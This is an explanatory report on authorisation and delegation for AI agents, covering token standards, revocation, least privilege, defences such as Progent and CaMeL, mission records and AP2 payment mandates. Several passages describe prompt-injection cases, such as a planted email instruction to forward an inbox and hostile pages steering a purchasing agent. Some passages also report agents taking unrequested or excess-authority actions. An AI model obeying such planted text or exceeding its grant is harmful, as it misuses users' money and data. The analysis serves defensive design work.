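Each grant is narrower than the one before it, which engineers call *attenuation*. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, requires this. No step may pass on more authority than the delegator holds, and systems must validate the whole chain. The proposals below differ mainly in who narrows the grant and who must be online at the time.

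With *token exchange*, the purchasing agent presents its token to an authorisation server and requests a narrower one for the sourcing agent. The server applies its policy and issues the new token. This keeps policy in one place and makes revocation simpler, according to South, but every handover has to wait for the server.

The token exchange standard lets a server nest one `act` field inside another, so the checkout agent's token could list the sourcing agent and the purchasing agent as earlier actors. The objection in *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) that the new token contains no record of the original chain is therefore too strong. Under the standard, however, those earlier names are for information only, and the receiver is to base its decision on the user and the current actor. The list is also the server's account, which the agents themselves have not signed.

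One server can't easily cover this example, because the firm, the sourcing company and the supplier would each run their own. *Identity chaining* connects these servers in two steps. The agent gets a signed statement from the server in its own domain, addressed to the server in the next one. If the next server trusts the first, it accepts the statement and issues a token for its own services. The two organisations have to arrange that trust beforehand and agree on what each scope means. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one hop well but that there is no widely deployed standard for verifying several.

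*Transaction tokens* have a narrower use, within a company's internal services. After the supplier accepts the order, its ordering service may call stock control, billing and shipping. A transaction token accompanies the request so that each service can identify whom it is acting for. A draft version for agents adds fields for the principal and the actor. According to Prakash, the draft has no rules for narrowing authority as the request passes between services, and it works only within one trust domain. The supplier's billing department could use the token to identify the customer, but the token wouldn't help the supplier check what happened before the order arrived.

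### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Some tokens let the holder add limits without contacting anyone. *Macaroons*, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with HMAC, a function that computes a short fingerprint from a secret key and a message and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The issuer starts with a root key `K` and an identifier, and each added condition uses the previous fingerprint as its key:

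- `s0 = HMAC(K, identifier)`
- `s1 = HMAC(s0, "A4 paper only")`
- `s2 = HMAC(s1, "at most $200")`

The purchasing agent passes the identifier, both conditions and `s2` to the sourcing agent, but keeps `s0` and `s1`. The sourcing agent can add a further condition by computing `s3` from `s2`, but it can't remove the $200 limit without `s1`. A verifier that knows `K` repeats the whole calculation and compares the result with the last fingerprint.

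Prakash objects that every verifier needs the root key, and anyone with the root key can forge tokens. This is serious if the firm issues a macaroon for use at twenty suppliers, since each of them could forge orders from the firm. It matters much less if a supplier issues the macaroon for its own API and is the only one to check it.

*Biscuit* tokens use public-key signatures instead of a shared secret. Each holder can append a signed block with further restrictions, and a verifier needs only the original issuer's public key. The restrictions are written in Datalog, a small logic language that can express conditions such as a list of permitted tools or an expiry time.

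Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit. It adds a way to look up agents' keys, rules for carrying the tokens over MCP and other protocols, and optional blocks in which an agent records what it did. The paper order would produce a token like this:

1. The firm signs the first block, which contains the $500 ceiling, the permitted operations, the expiry time and the maximum number of further delegations.
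2. The purchasing agent appends a block that names the sourcing agent, lowers the ceiling to $200 and gives a reason for the handover. It signs this block with its own key.
3. The sourcing agent creates a new key pair for the checkout agent, then appends and signs a block with the $120 ceiling and the ten-minute expiry.
4. The checkout agent sends the token with its order. The supplier looks up the firm's public key, verifies every signature and checks that no block widens an earlier one.
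5. The checkout agent may append a final block with the result and the cost.

Prakash implemented and tested the protocol in two programming languages. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and verifying a chain of five took less than a millisecond. In ten runs with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol took about 2.4 milliseconds out of 2.7 seconds. Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle, although he ran all the tests on one machine.

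In its security test, AIP rejected all 600 attacks, a hundred in each of six categories. Ordinary JWTs missed two categories: delegating further than the first block allowed, and leaving the reason for a delegation blank. Ordinary JWTs have no rule against either, so the test mostly confirms that AIP enforces rules it introduced. An agent can also satisfy the rule requiring a reason by entering any text.

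### What the supplier can verify

If all three hops use a token like this, the supplier can verify that the first block came from a key the firm published and that each agent named in the chain signed the next handover. It can also check the order against the narrowest limits: A4 paper, from this supplier, for no more than $120, before 10:10. An attacker who took over the checkout agent couldn't raise the spending limit back to $500.

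The supplier can't verify how much the firm has already spent. An AIP budget is a ceiling for a single token, and there is no running total unless the software running the agents keeps one. The purchasing agent could issue the same $200 allowance to five sourcing agents. All five tokens would verify, and together they would permit $1,000 of spending under a $500 grant. A per-token ceiling is even less suited to the office manager's actual limit, which was $500 a month. Prakash recommends tokens that last less than an hour, so the firm's system has to issue a new first block for each job and record what the earlier jobs cost.

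The supplier also can't tell why an agent signed. If a hostile web page tricked the purchasing agent at the second hop, the signature is still valid and the limits still tighten along the chain. Prakash says the protocol doesn't prevent agents from misusing their authority or colluding within the granted limits. Attenuation limits the damage such a mistake can do, more so at each hop, but it can't make up for a bad decision near the top. In a chain that people set up to save themselves work, the order may go unchecked until the paper arrives.

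### When one link can't be checked

South and colleagues' design concentrates on the first hop, from the person to the agent, and uses three tokens. An OpenID provider, meaning a login service such as Google's, issues an ID token for the user, just as it does when she signs into a website. An agent ID token describes the agent and may include its capabilities and known limitations. The user then signs a *delegation token*, which contains references to the other two (such as their hashes), an expiry time, any limits and perhaps a summary of the goal. A service that trusts the provider can check that the references match. The user's signature ties her to a particular agent, so an agent can't simply claim to work for her.

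They extend this to further agents. In their example, a project management agent called Alice needs financial data from an accounting agent called Bob. Alice forwards the user's request and describes her own permissions in ordinary language. Bob replies with a structured version, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the user or Alice approves it.

The design seems most open to objection at this handover, because one link that nobody can verify undermines every later link. Suppose Bob misreads the permissions and Alice, also a language model, approves the result. Bob can then issue correctly signed and ever narrower grants to other agents. Each is valid relative to the one before, but the last receiver can't show that any of them falls within what the user allowed. The same thing happens if one agent in the chain logs in through a browser or uses a shared API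 key, since the next service receives a new request with no history. South's later white paper implies as much when it requires the final service to verify the entire path back to the original user, not just the last agent.

If the supplier insists on tracing authority back to the office manager, the objection is correct, however careful the later hops are. But suppliers have long sold to buyers whose own customers they never meet. If the paper supplier can verify everything back to the sourcing company and has a contract with it, the supplier can bill that company, which then settles with the firm. The chain then shows who takes responsibility for the order but no longer shows what the office manager wanted. That works for a $120 order of paper but works badly for medical records, where the patient's permission is what matters and a later payment doesn't undo the disclosure.

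South and colleagues acknowledge that the design also has drawbacks. Users may have to sign in separately to every service their agent visits. The OpenID provider can observe which services each agent uses and build a profile of the user. When limits apply at an outside service, the user depends on that service to enforce them.

### Revoking a grant in the middle

At 10:05 the firm learns that an attacker has taken over the sourcing agent. It wants to cut off that agent and everything below it while keeping the purchasing agent running.

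If the chain used token exchange, the authorisation server can refuse to issue more tokens to the sourcing agent. Existing tokens may keep working until they expire, unless the supplier checks each one with the server. If holders narrow their tokens themselves, the firm may not know the checkout agent exists, and so may have no list of tokens to cancel. The firm could withdraw its own key, but this would also stop every other agent that gets its authority from that key. To remove only the sourcing agent's branch, the supplier would have to check every signer in the chain against a current list of revoked keys.

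Prakash relies mostly on tokens expiring, and AIP's first version has no revocation infrastructure. An operator may publish the address of a revocation list, but neither of his implementations enforces it. In the example, the checkout agent's token stops working at 10:10, but the attacker controls the sourcing agent and can use it to create new checkout agents until its own grant expires at 10:30.

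South thinks expiry alone doesn't suit agents because they can do so much in a short time, and describes revocation in chains as largely unsolved. The white paper points to the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol organisations use to tell each other about security events almost immediately, and to commands a login provider can send to a service to end an account's session. Both could help if the supplier has agreed to receive such messages, but a supplier the sourcing agent found ten minutes ago probably hasn't.

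South also suggests capping the number of times an agent can use a credential, to limit the damage if revocation comes late. Someone then has to count the uses. When the checkout agent's grant covers one order at one named supplier, that supplier can record the token and refuse it the second time. But if the sourcing agent's grant covers one order at any supplier, twenty suppliers could each accept it once without knowing about the others.

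After a successful revocation, the agent may still be registered and able to get new tokens. South therefore distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which permanently removes the agent's identity and all its permissions from every connected system. The firm can de-provision its own purchasing agent. The sourcing agent belongs to another company, so the firm can only stop delegating to it and ask that company to remove it.

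## Setting the limits of an agent's authority

How much harm a hijacked agent can do before someone revokes its grant depends on what the grant allows. Security engineers follow the rule of *least privilege*, which gives each program only the permissions its job requires. To apply this rule to the purchasing agent, the firm needs a notation that can express the agent's limits and a way to work out which permissions the job will require. OAuth's scopes are a poor notation for a limit like $500 a month, and an agent's job is hard to describe before the agent starts it.

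### The paper order in three notations

In ordinary OAuth, the firm's instruction shrinks to two words:

```
catalogue:read orders:create
```

With these scopes, the supplier can refuse an agent that tries to change the delivery address, but it has no grounds to refuse a $900 order or an order for a printer. The supplier could invent a scope such as `orders:create:paper:max500`, but it would need another scope for every combination of product and amount a customer might want.

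Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396, give the example of permission to transfer 45 euros to one particular merchant, which is too specific for a scope. Their standard lets the client send a structured request called `authorization_details` instead. The paper grant might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "https://supplier.example/purchase",
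  "actions": ["create_order"],
  "locations": ["https://orders.supplier.example"],
  "identifier": "account-4417",
  "product": "printer-paper",
  "max_order_total": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "500.00"},
  "valid_until": "2026-11-30"
}
```

The authorisation server asks the office manager to approve these details and then passes them to the ordering API, usually inside the token. Only the `type` field is required, and it determines which other fields may appear. The standard suggests five other fields that any API can use: locations, actions, kinds of data, a particular resource and levels of privilege. It has no field for an amount or a time limit, so the supplier has to define `max_order_total` and `valid_until` itself. Another supplier may use different names, and its server must reject any field it doesn't recognise. An agent that finds a new supplier also has no standard way to look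 up the right fields. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes publishing descriptions of them.

An object grants every combination of the actions and products it lists. If one object lists the actions "create" and "cancel" and the products "paper" and "toner", the agent is allowed to order toner, even if the firm only wanted it to cancel an old toner order. The firm would need separate objects for paper and toner to prevent this. There is also no standard way to tell whether one request is narrower than another, since "write" includes "read" in some APIs but not in others. Each supplier therefore has to write its own comparison rules before an agent can pass on a reduced grant.

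A policy evaluated at each call is a rule that software applies to every order as it comes in, using the details of the order and whatever else it has on record:

```
allow create_order
when  item is printer paper
and   spent this month + order total <= $500
```

Here is how four orders would fare:

| Order | Scope string | Structured request | Policy at each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $90 printer | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
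| $900 of paper at once | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| $300 of paper, after $300 earlier in the month | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| $120 of paper, when the cupboard is full | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The order to restock a full cupboard passes all three because none of them includes the firm's stock level. The firm could add a stock count to the policy if it keeps one and sends it to whoever runs the check.

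### Keeping a running total

The structured request compares every order with the same $500. Three orders of $200 each pass, because 200 is less than 500, and together they cost $600. In general, a limit of *L* on each order lets an agent spend up to *n* × *L* in *n* orders, so ten orders could cost $5,000. A running total catches the third order:

- $0 + $200 = $200: accept
- $200 + $200 = $400: accept
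- $400 + $200 = $600: refuse

Renaming the field to `max_monthly_total` would express the firm's intent more accurately, but a token is fixed text and can't track spending. Somebody has to record each order and subtract its cost from the remaining budget.

The supplier can do this for its own sales, which is enough if the firm buys paper nowhere else. If the agent spends $300 at each of two suppliers, neither can tell that it has broken the limit. The firm could send every order through its own gateway, or use a payment card with a monthly limit. The total would then cover all suppliers, but each supplier would have to rely on the firm or the card company to enforce the limit.

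Even a single ledger can allow overspending when several agents use it at once. Suppose the firm has $100 left for the month and two copies of the agent each want to spend $80. If both read the balance before either spends, they both see enough money and together spend $160. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual remedy of checking the balance and reserving the money in one indivisible step, so that the second copy finds only $20.

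Retries are harder to handle because when an order times out, the agent can't tell whether the supplier received it. Ordinary software repeats the request under the same identifier, and the supplier discards the duplicate. But an agent may respond by splitting the order, changing the quantity or going to another supplier, so the new request no longer matches the old one. The ledger still has money reserved for the first attempt. If the firm releases that money, the agent may overspend, and if the firm holds it indefinitely, the agent may not have enough left to buy the paper the office needs. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the outcome as unknown until the supplier confirms what happened.

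### Trust management

Checking requests against a policy is much older than AI agents. In the 1990s, most work on authentication aimed to tie public keys to names. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996), in *Decentralized Trust Management*, pointed out that certificates answered the question "who is the holder of this public key?", while an application needed an answer to "can we trust this public key for this purpose?" After checking a certificate, the application still had to look up the holder's name in a list of permitted actions.

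Their prototype, PolicyMaker, left out the name and attached to each key a small program, called a filter, that accepts or rejects a description of a proposed action. In one of their examples, which could apply to the paper-buying firm, a key may sign purchase orders alone for up to $500, or for up to $5,000 if another authorised key countersigns.

In simplified notation, the supplier's check on the agent would look like this:

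```
POLICY    ASSERTS   firm-key   WHERE account is "firm.example"
firm-key  ASSERTS   agent-key  WHERE item is paper, total <= 500
agent-key REQUESTS  "account: firm.example, item: paper, total: 200"
```

The first line is the supplier's rule, which trusts the firm's key for the firm's account. The second is a credential the firm signed for its agent. PolicyMaker looks for a chain from the supplier's rule to the requesting key and approves the order if every filter in the chain accepts it.

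Compliance checks suit agents even better than they suited the software of 1996, because an agent's identity is a poor guide to what it will order, and a compliance check doesn't depend on predicting that. The same order gets the same result whether it comes from a careful model, a careless one or one that a hostile web page has tricked. The supplier still needs to know whom to bill, but that is separate from deciding whether to accept the order.

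PolicyMaker wouldn't catch the three $200 orders by itself. A filter receives the current action and some context, such as the date and time, so the supplier's application would have to add the month's spending to its description of the action. Blaze and colleagues warned that the application has to describe actions accurately, and that people can write policies with consequences they didn't expect.

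### Steps that nobody planned

The permissions an agent needs often become clear only partway through a job. By contrast, a stock-control script calls one ordering API, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent only needs to find that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now needs permission to read more email and to post on Slack. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, which would require permission to send email.

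The legitimate request and the attack both reach the agent as text it reads during the job. Granting everything an email assistant might ever need could let the attack succeed, while granting only what the user's own sentence mentioned would have stopped the agent after it opened Alice's email. South's white paper likewise says that scoping flexible agents in advance is at odds with least privilege. In practice, people tend towards the extremes. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a review of 290 public misuse reports, which found that users routinely had to choose between unrestricted access to their files and constant requests for approval.

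Some jobs do allow the agent to plan first. In *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, Jia and Peng (2026) propose that each tool publish the scopes it requires. The agent combines the scopes for the steps in its plan, removes duplicates and asks the user once for each authorisation server. The user sees fewer prompts, but by the last step the agent still holds the permissions for the first. Jia and Peng recommend exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step and revoking it at the end. They also expect some users to approve a long list without understanding it. If the plan changes, the agent has to ask again.

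Zhou and Zhang think least privilege has to start when the agent chooses its plan. To find cheap paper, the purchasing agent could compare public price lists, or it could upload the firm's purchase history to an outside price-comparison service. A system that only removes permissions the chosen plan doesn't need would let the second plan keep its upload permission, even though the job doesn't require the upload. They propose that the permissions a plan π needs, *A*(π), should fall within the current grant *G*, or *A*(π) ⊆ *G*. The agent should look for an adequate plan that meets this condition and request a wider grant only if it finds none. Zhou and Zhang also suggest authorising a limited search first, as with the catalogue-only token for comparing prices.

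### Deriving permissions from the task

Software can enforce narrow permissions once somebody has written them. *AC4A* (2026), for instance, describes a system that kept agents within set permissions on Outlook Calendar and Expedia, but it treats the choice of permissions as out of scope. Several research groups have tried to derive permissions from the agent's task.

The most direct method is to predict from the user's words which permissions an agent needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested two classifiers on 100 tasks from an invented company, with 15 possible permissions such as reading a database or sending external email. One was RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 similar tasks. The other was Claude Haiku 4.5, which got six examples in its prompt.

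| Classifier | Tasks missing a permission they needed | Tasks given a permission they didn't need |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use that required fewer than 10% of tasks to be missing a permission and an average precision of at least 0.90. Neither classifier met it at any setting. Noyan also reports that the full system removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted permissions that an agent with every permission would hold, compared with 27.9% for limits based only on the user's department. These figures include the removal of permissions the tasks needed, and they don't measure how many attacks were stopped. If an attacker alters the task description a classifier reads, the classifier will grant whatever permissions the altered version calls for.

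Progent, the system by Shi and colleagues, lets the permissions change during the job. It sits between the agent and its tools and works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's task and writes rules stating which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. For Alice's email, the first rule allows only a search for that message.
2. Ordinary software compares each tool call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.
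3. After each result, the language model may propose new rules.
4. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, determines whether the new rules would allow anything that the old ones didn't.
5. If they wouldn't, Progent applies them automatically. If they would, somebody has to approve them first.

A planted instruction may cause the model to propose permission to send email, but the solver will classify that proposal as an expansion. It must also classify rules that drop one permission and add another as expansions, or the guarantee fails.

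Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures an agent's useful work separately from the success of prompt-injection attacks. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 1.0% when it was running. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that the agents remained as useful as before on both. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

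The result depends on who approves each expansion. Progent can refuse every expansion, which would have stopped the agent at Alice's email, or accept every expansion, which would remove the protection. Asking a person to decide avoids both problems only if that person can recognise an attack. An attacker may also be able to manipulate automatic narrowing. If the firm lets its agent buy from any supplier, a hostile page might persuade the rule-writing model to narrow the choice to the attacker's shop. The agent would gain no new permission, but it could then buy only from the attacker.

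CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, extracts facts from web pages and other outside text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. For the paper order, the program might fetch three price lists, have the quarantined model extract the prices, and order from the cheapest supplier. If a page contained a hidden instruction to buy forty cartons, the instruction would never reach the privileged model. A supplier could still win the order by listing a false price on its page.

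According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt-injection attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. One would expect the loss in tasks like handling Alice's email, where the agent has to follow instructions in a message that the planning model isn't supposed to read.

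Rashidi reports that a system called Open Agent Passport cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy. A policy that blocked every action would also produce a rate of 0%, so a low rate means little without the number of tasks completed.

The results also may not carry over to stronger models. Progent checks calls against rules in the same way however capable the agent is, but the quality of the rules depends on the model that writes them. Noyan used a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 2025, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL will cause fewer tasks to fail as models get better at planning and writing code, which is plausible but untested.

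Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) tried training a small, 4-billion-parameter model to use no more authority than a task needs. In a study of 400 tasks, this reduced the rate of excess-authority events by 6.99 percentage points, and the model kept its earlier abilities. They recommend such training as an extra layer of control, not a replacement for permission checks.

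### Limits that the supplier never receives

Progent runs on the firm's side, between the agent and its tools. The paper supplier can't tell whether the firm uses it, or what rules it has produced.

Zhou and Zhang describe how a limit can be lost before it reaches the outside service. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the agent's system records this correctly. But the credential it obtains for the mail service contains only a general permission to send mail. If the agent writes to Bob, the mail service finds the credential valid and delivers the message. Similarly, the firm's software may hold a precise rule about printer paper while the supplier's token contains only `orders:create`, so anyone who steals the token and bypasses the firm's software can order a printer.

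The firm could put its limits in a structured request, if the supplier has defined fields for them, or the supplier could ask a policy server for a decision. *AuthZEN Request/Response Profile for OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Brossard, Gazitt and Babeanu, 2024) is a draft of a common format for such questions, so that products from different vendors could exchange them. A policy server run by the firm could also keep the monthly total across all the firm's suppliers, but each supplier would have to consult it before accepting an order.

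Someone still has to write the rule correctly. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumed an honest policy author, and none addressed mistakes in the policy. If a language model turns the firm's instruction into a $500 monthly limit but leaves out "printer paper", the software will enforce only the spending limit, so the agent can spend the money on chairs.

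## Recording what the operator intended

If a rule does not specify "printer paper", the agent can buy chairs, because the software enforcing the rule has no record of the task it was written for. Several engineers therefore propose recording the task so that somebody can compare an agent's later requests with it.

The paper-buying firm is both principal and operator, but these are often different parties. Suppose a customer asks a travel company's agent to plan and book a trip for two to Japan next month for about $5,000, and to show her an itinerary before booking. She is the principal, the travel company is the operator, and the airlines and hotels are the receiving systems.

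### Four meanings of intent

People use "intent" for at least four things, and in the Japan booking they can all differ:

| Meaning | Example | Who could record it |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the instruction | Two people, next month, about $5,000, itinerary first | The customer or the agent's software |
| What the principal wanted | A trip her elderly mother can manage | The customer, in part |
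| The operator's policy | Suggest partner hotels first | The travel company |
| The agent's current objective | Find any free room in Kyoto for the 9th | Nobody, reliably |

The customer doesn't state most of what she wants. She may not think to mention that her mother can't climb stairs until the agent suggests a guesthouse without a lift. She may never learn about the company's policy.

The agent's current objective is the hardest to establish, because it can shift whenever the model receives new text. Halfway through the job, the agent may be looking for any free room in Kyoto, regardless of the budget. A model can write out a plan, which is useful evidence, but its next step may depart from that plan.

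Komaitis asked whether an agent's objectives still match its operator's intentions. Even if they match here, the customer could get a bad deal, because an agent that steers her towards a partner hotel is doing what the travel company intended.

Economists study this conflict in *principal–agent theory*, where an agent is anyone who acts for somebody else but has their own interests and knows things the other party can't observe. That describes the travel company better than its software. Suppose two Kyoto hotels fit the request equally well. One charges $170 a night and pays no commission, while the other charges $190 and pays the company 15%. Booking the second earns the company $28.50 a night and costs the customer an extra $20.

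The usual remedies are to tie the agent's pay to the principal's results or to monitor what the agent does. Recording the task helps with monitoring, but only if the record contains a requirement the company could violate, and "about $5,000", for example, doesn't rule out the more expensive hotel.

### Judging requests against a mission

Kasselman and colleagues call the task or objective that an agent pursues its *mission*. They expect someone to translate the mission into the permissions it requires before the agent requests any, but they leave the method out of scope. Two other proposals start from this gap.

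Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, describes an alternative to OAuth for agents. Hardt also edited the OAuth 2.0 specification. His new design includes a *person server*, a service that represents the customer and decides which requests fit her mission. Missions are optional in AAuth. The Japan trip is Hardt's own example, and it would go roughly like this:

1. The agent sends the person server a description of the trip in ordinary language. It may add lists of the tools and websites it expects to use.
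2. The server can show the proposal to the customer, who may question the agent about it or change the text.
3. The server stores the approved text and computes its hash. The agent's later tokens contain this hash, but not the text.
4. When the agent needs access to a hotel's booking service, it can give the server a reason. The server compares the request with the mission and with a log of the agent's earlier dealings with it. It can then approve the request, refuse it or consult the customer.
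5. If the chosen hotel is full, the agent reports the change and proposes another one nearby. The server may accept this itself or ask the customer first.
6. The agent submits a summary of what it booked and spent. The server marks the mission as completed only if the customer accepts the summary.

The hash prevents the person server from quietly substituting a different description after a dispute begins. An auditor who has the approved text can confirm that a hotel token was issued under that mission, but can't tell from the hash whether the hotel was a sensible choice for the trip.

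The approved text never changes, but later updates can broaden the job. The customer has to approve an update only if the server decides that the change is large enough. The original hash remains in use, so an auditor has to read the accepted updates as well as the original mission. If the server had accepted an update raising the budget to $7,000, the budget in the original mission would still be $5,000.

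The protocol does not enforce some parts of the record. Hardt's example lets the agent search the web and read pages without asking each time, but nothing in the protocol stops its program from calling other tools, and nobody outside the agent's own software can observe those calls. Hardt says that a person's leverage over them lies in choosing an agent provider. For the travel customer, this means trusting the company whose commission policy may be the problem. The token is a firmer control because a hotel can refuse a request that lacks one.

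#### Why the mission is in ordinary language

Hardt chose not to turn missions into rules that software can evaluate. Ordinary policy software can check whether an agent has permission to read certain data, but not whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. He argues that earlier attempts to share detailed permission formats across organisations failed to scale because the parties had to agree on what each permission meant. Structured OAuth requests have the same problem, as the paper supplier's home-made fields showed.

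Somebody therefore has to exercise judgement. Hardt allows either the customer or a second AI agent acting for her to decide. The second agent could catch an absurd flight that satisfies every formal rule. But it may misread the mission too, and it relies partly on a justification written by the travel agent. If a hostile web page has taken over the travel agent, the page's author can influence that justification.

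The idea has a military origin. *AAuth Mission* (2026), an earlier exploratory draft by Hardt, compares missions with *Auftragstaktik*, or mission command, in which a commander gives a unit an objective, the intent behind it and some constraints, then leaves it to work out the details. The comparison overstates how much the agent has to work with. An officer and a subordinate usually share years of training that help the subordinate fill in what an order omits, whereas the travel customer and the agent may share only one paragraph of text.

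AAuth also does little to help the hotel judge the booking for itself. Hardt argues that sending the mission to every hotel would expose private information and give a false promise of enforcement, because a hotel can't see the rest of the trip. This seems right, but the hotel then has to rely on a person server's judgement without being able to repeat it.

### A task that outlasts its tokens

*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) keeps OAuth and adds a lasting record of the task. McGuinness points out that every token can be valid and every request within scope even after the user has withdrawn approval for the job. If the customer cancels her trip, the agent's hotel token can remain valid even though she no longer needs a hotel.

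Software that runs agents may keep a job going through restarts and changes of device, but that does not mean the job should continue. *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction* distinguishes a session, which shows that the software survived, from a mission, which governs whether its work still has approval.

In McGuinness's design, the agent submits a structured description containing a goal, the services it needs and an expiry time. It can add constraints and signs of success. In one example, an agent reconciles a company's third-quarter invoices and posts adjustments under $500. Its description names one accounting system, expires at the end of the year and lets the authorisation server issue tokens at most 200 times.

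The authorisation server turns this description into specific permissions and shows them to an approver. If she accepts, the server stores one hash of the description and another of the permissions. Each access token contains some or all of the permissions and a reference to the mission. When the mission expires or somebody revokes it, the server stops issuing and renewing tokens. Existing tokens may still work until they expire, and revocation doesn't undo a completed booking.

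The two designs put the decisive judgement in different places:

| | AAuth | Mission-Bound OAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Main object of approval | A description in ordinary language | Permissions derived from a description |
| Check on later requests | The person server compares them with the description and log | The receiving system compares them with the permissions |
| Change that widens the job | An update, which the person server may accept by itself | A new approval and a new mission |

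Mission-Bound OAuth gives the receiving system something it can check, but only after an authorisation server has done the difficult step of translating a description into permissions. McGuinness allows two servers to derive different permissions from the same description, just as two companies may have different policies. If a server uses a language model to write the permissions from free text, he accepts that the result may not be reproducible. He asks such servers to disclose this and keep their inputs for later review.

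McGuinness prefers a more predictable method in which the agent proposes detailed permissions and the server can only narrow them. The same proposal and policy version must then produce the same result. The drawback is that the agent must do more to translate the customer's words into permissions. He doesn't specify how the agent should do this, and he says his protocol does not try to verify intent.

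The design suits the invoice job better than the Japan trip. All the invoices are in one company's system, and a rule such as "adjustments under $500" can cover invoices that nobody has listed yet. The trip involves an airline, several hotels and perhaps a railway, each with its own authorisation server. The basic design covers one organisation, and a companion document extends it by one step to another organisation. The design also has no cumulative spending limit, so the $5,000 budget would require a separate metering system.

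### Mandates for payments

Payments have the most developed records of intent, probably because the same few facts matter in almost every purchase: the goods, the price, the seller and the payment method. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The launch version used *mandates*, which are signed, machine-readable statements of what somebody allows an agent to buy or do. It had an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate.

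The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types. A checkout mandate concerns the goods and a payment mandate concerns the money. Each can be *open*, meaning that it sets conditions for a future purchase, or *closed*, meaning that it authorises one finished order. When the customer isn't present for the purchase, AP2 uses all four:

| Mandate | Contents | Usual signer | Who checks it |
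|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Conditions on what the agent may buy | Customer | Merchant |
| Closed checkout | One finished order, identified by a hash | Agent | Merchant |
| Open payment | Budget and permitted payment methods | Customer | Credential provider, sometimes the card network |
| Closed payment | One payment, tied to the hash of the same order | Agent | Credential provider, sometimes the card network |

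The *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, supplies the payment details. If the customer is present, she sees the finished order and signs the closed mandates herself, so she doesn't need open ones.

#### Buying two flights

Suppose the Japan customer tells the agent to buy two return tickets to Tokyo on particular dates if the total falls to $1,800 or less. She then goes to bed. The purchase would work as follows:

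1. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants. It drafts an open checkout mandate containing the flight conditions and an open payment mandate containing the spending limit.
2. A *trusted surface*, such as a confirmation screen, shows her the drafts. AP2 forbids the use of a language model here, so ordinary code has to control the screen. She confirms with a fingerprint or similar check, and the screen produces the signed mandates.
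3. Both mandates include the agent's public key, which ties them to this agent. They should expire as soon as the task allows.
4. During the night, the agent finds two tickets for $1,740. The airline sends it a signed description of the order.
5. The agent creates a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Each contains a hash of the airline's signed order, and the agent signs both with its own key.
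6. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider verifies the signatures and confirms that the payment meets the customer's conditions, then returns a payment credential for this order.
7. The agent sends that credential and the checkout mandates to the airline. The airline compares the hash with its own order, checks the flight conditions and has its payment processor take the money.
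8. The airline and the payment processor return receipts that refer to the mandates by their hashes.

If anyone changes the fare from $1,740 to $1,790 after step 4, the order's hash no longer matches, even though the new fare is still within the customer's limit. A payment approval for these flights also can't be used to pay for a different order at the same price. AP2 requires a signature method with a random element for the airline's order. Otherwise, someone who saw only the hash might work out what the customer bought by comparing that hash with the hashes of likely orders.

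These checks are much stronger than a token scoped to `orders:create`. If the agent tries to buy $2,400 tickets, the credential provider can refuse without interpreting anything a language model wrote. AP2 requires ordinary code to run all such checks, even when the merchant communicates through an agent.

The signer in step 2 may not be the customer, because AP2 also lets verifiers accept mandates signed by agent providers on a trusted list. The provider of the shopping agent may also supply the trusted surface. In the Japan booking, the travel company might therefore run the agent, control the confirmation screen and sign to confirm what the customer approved. The airline would then have strong evidence of what the company claimed, but its evidence of what the customer approved would be only as good as the company's honesty and the security of its ordinary software.

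#### Visa and Mastercard

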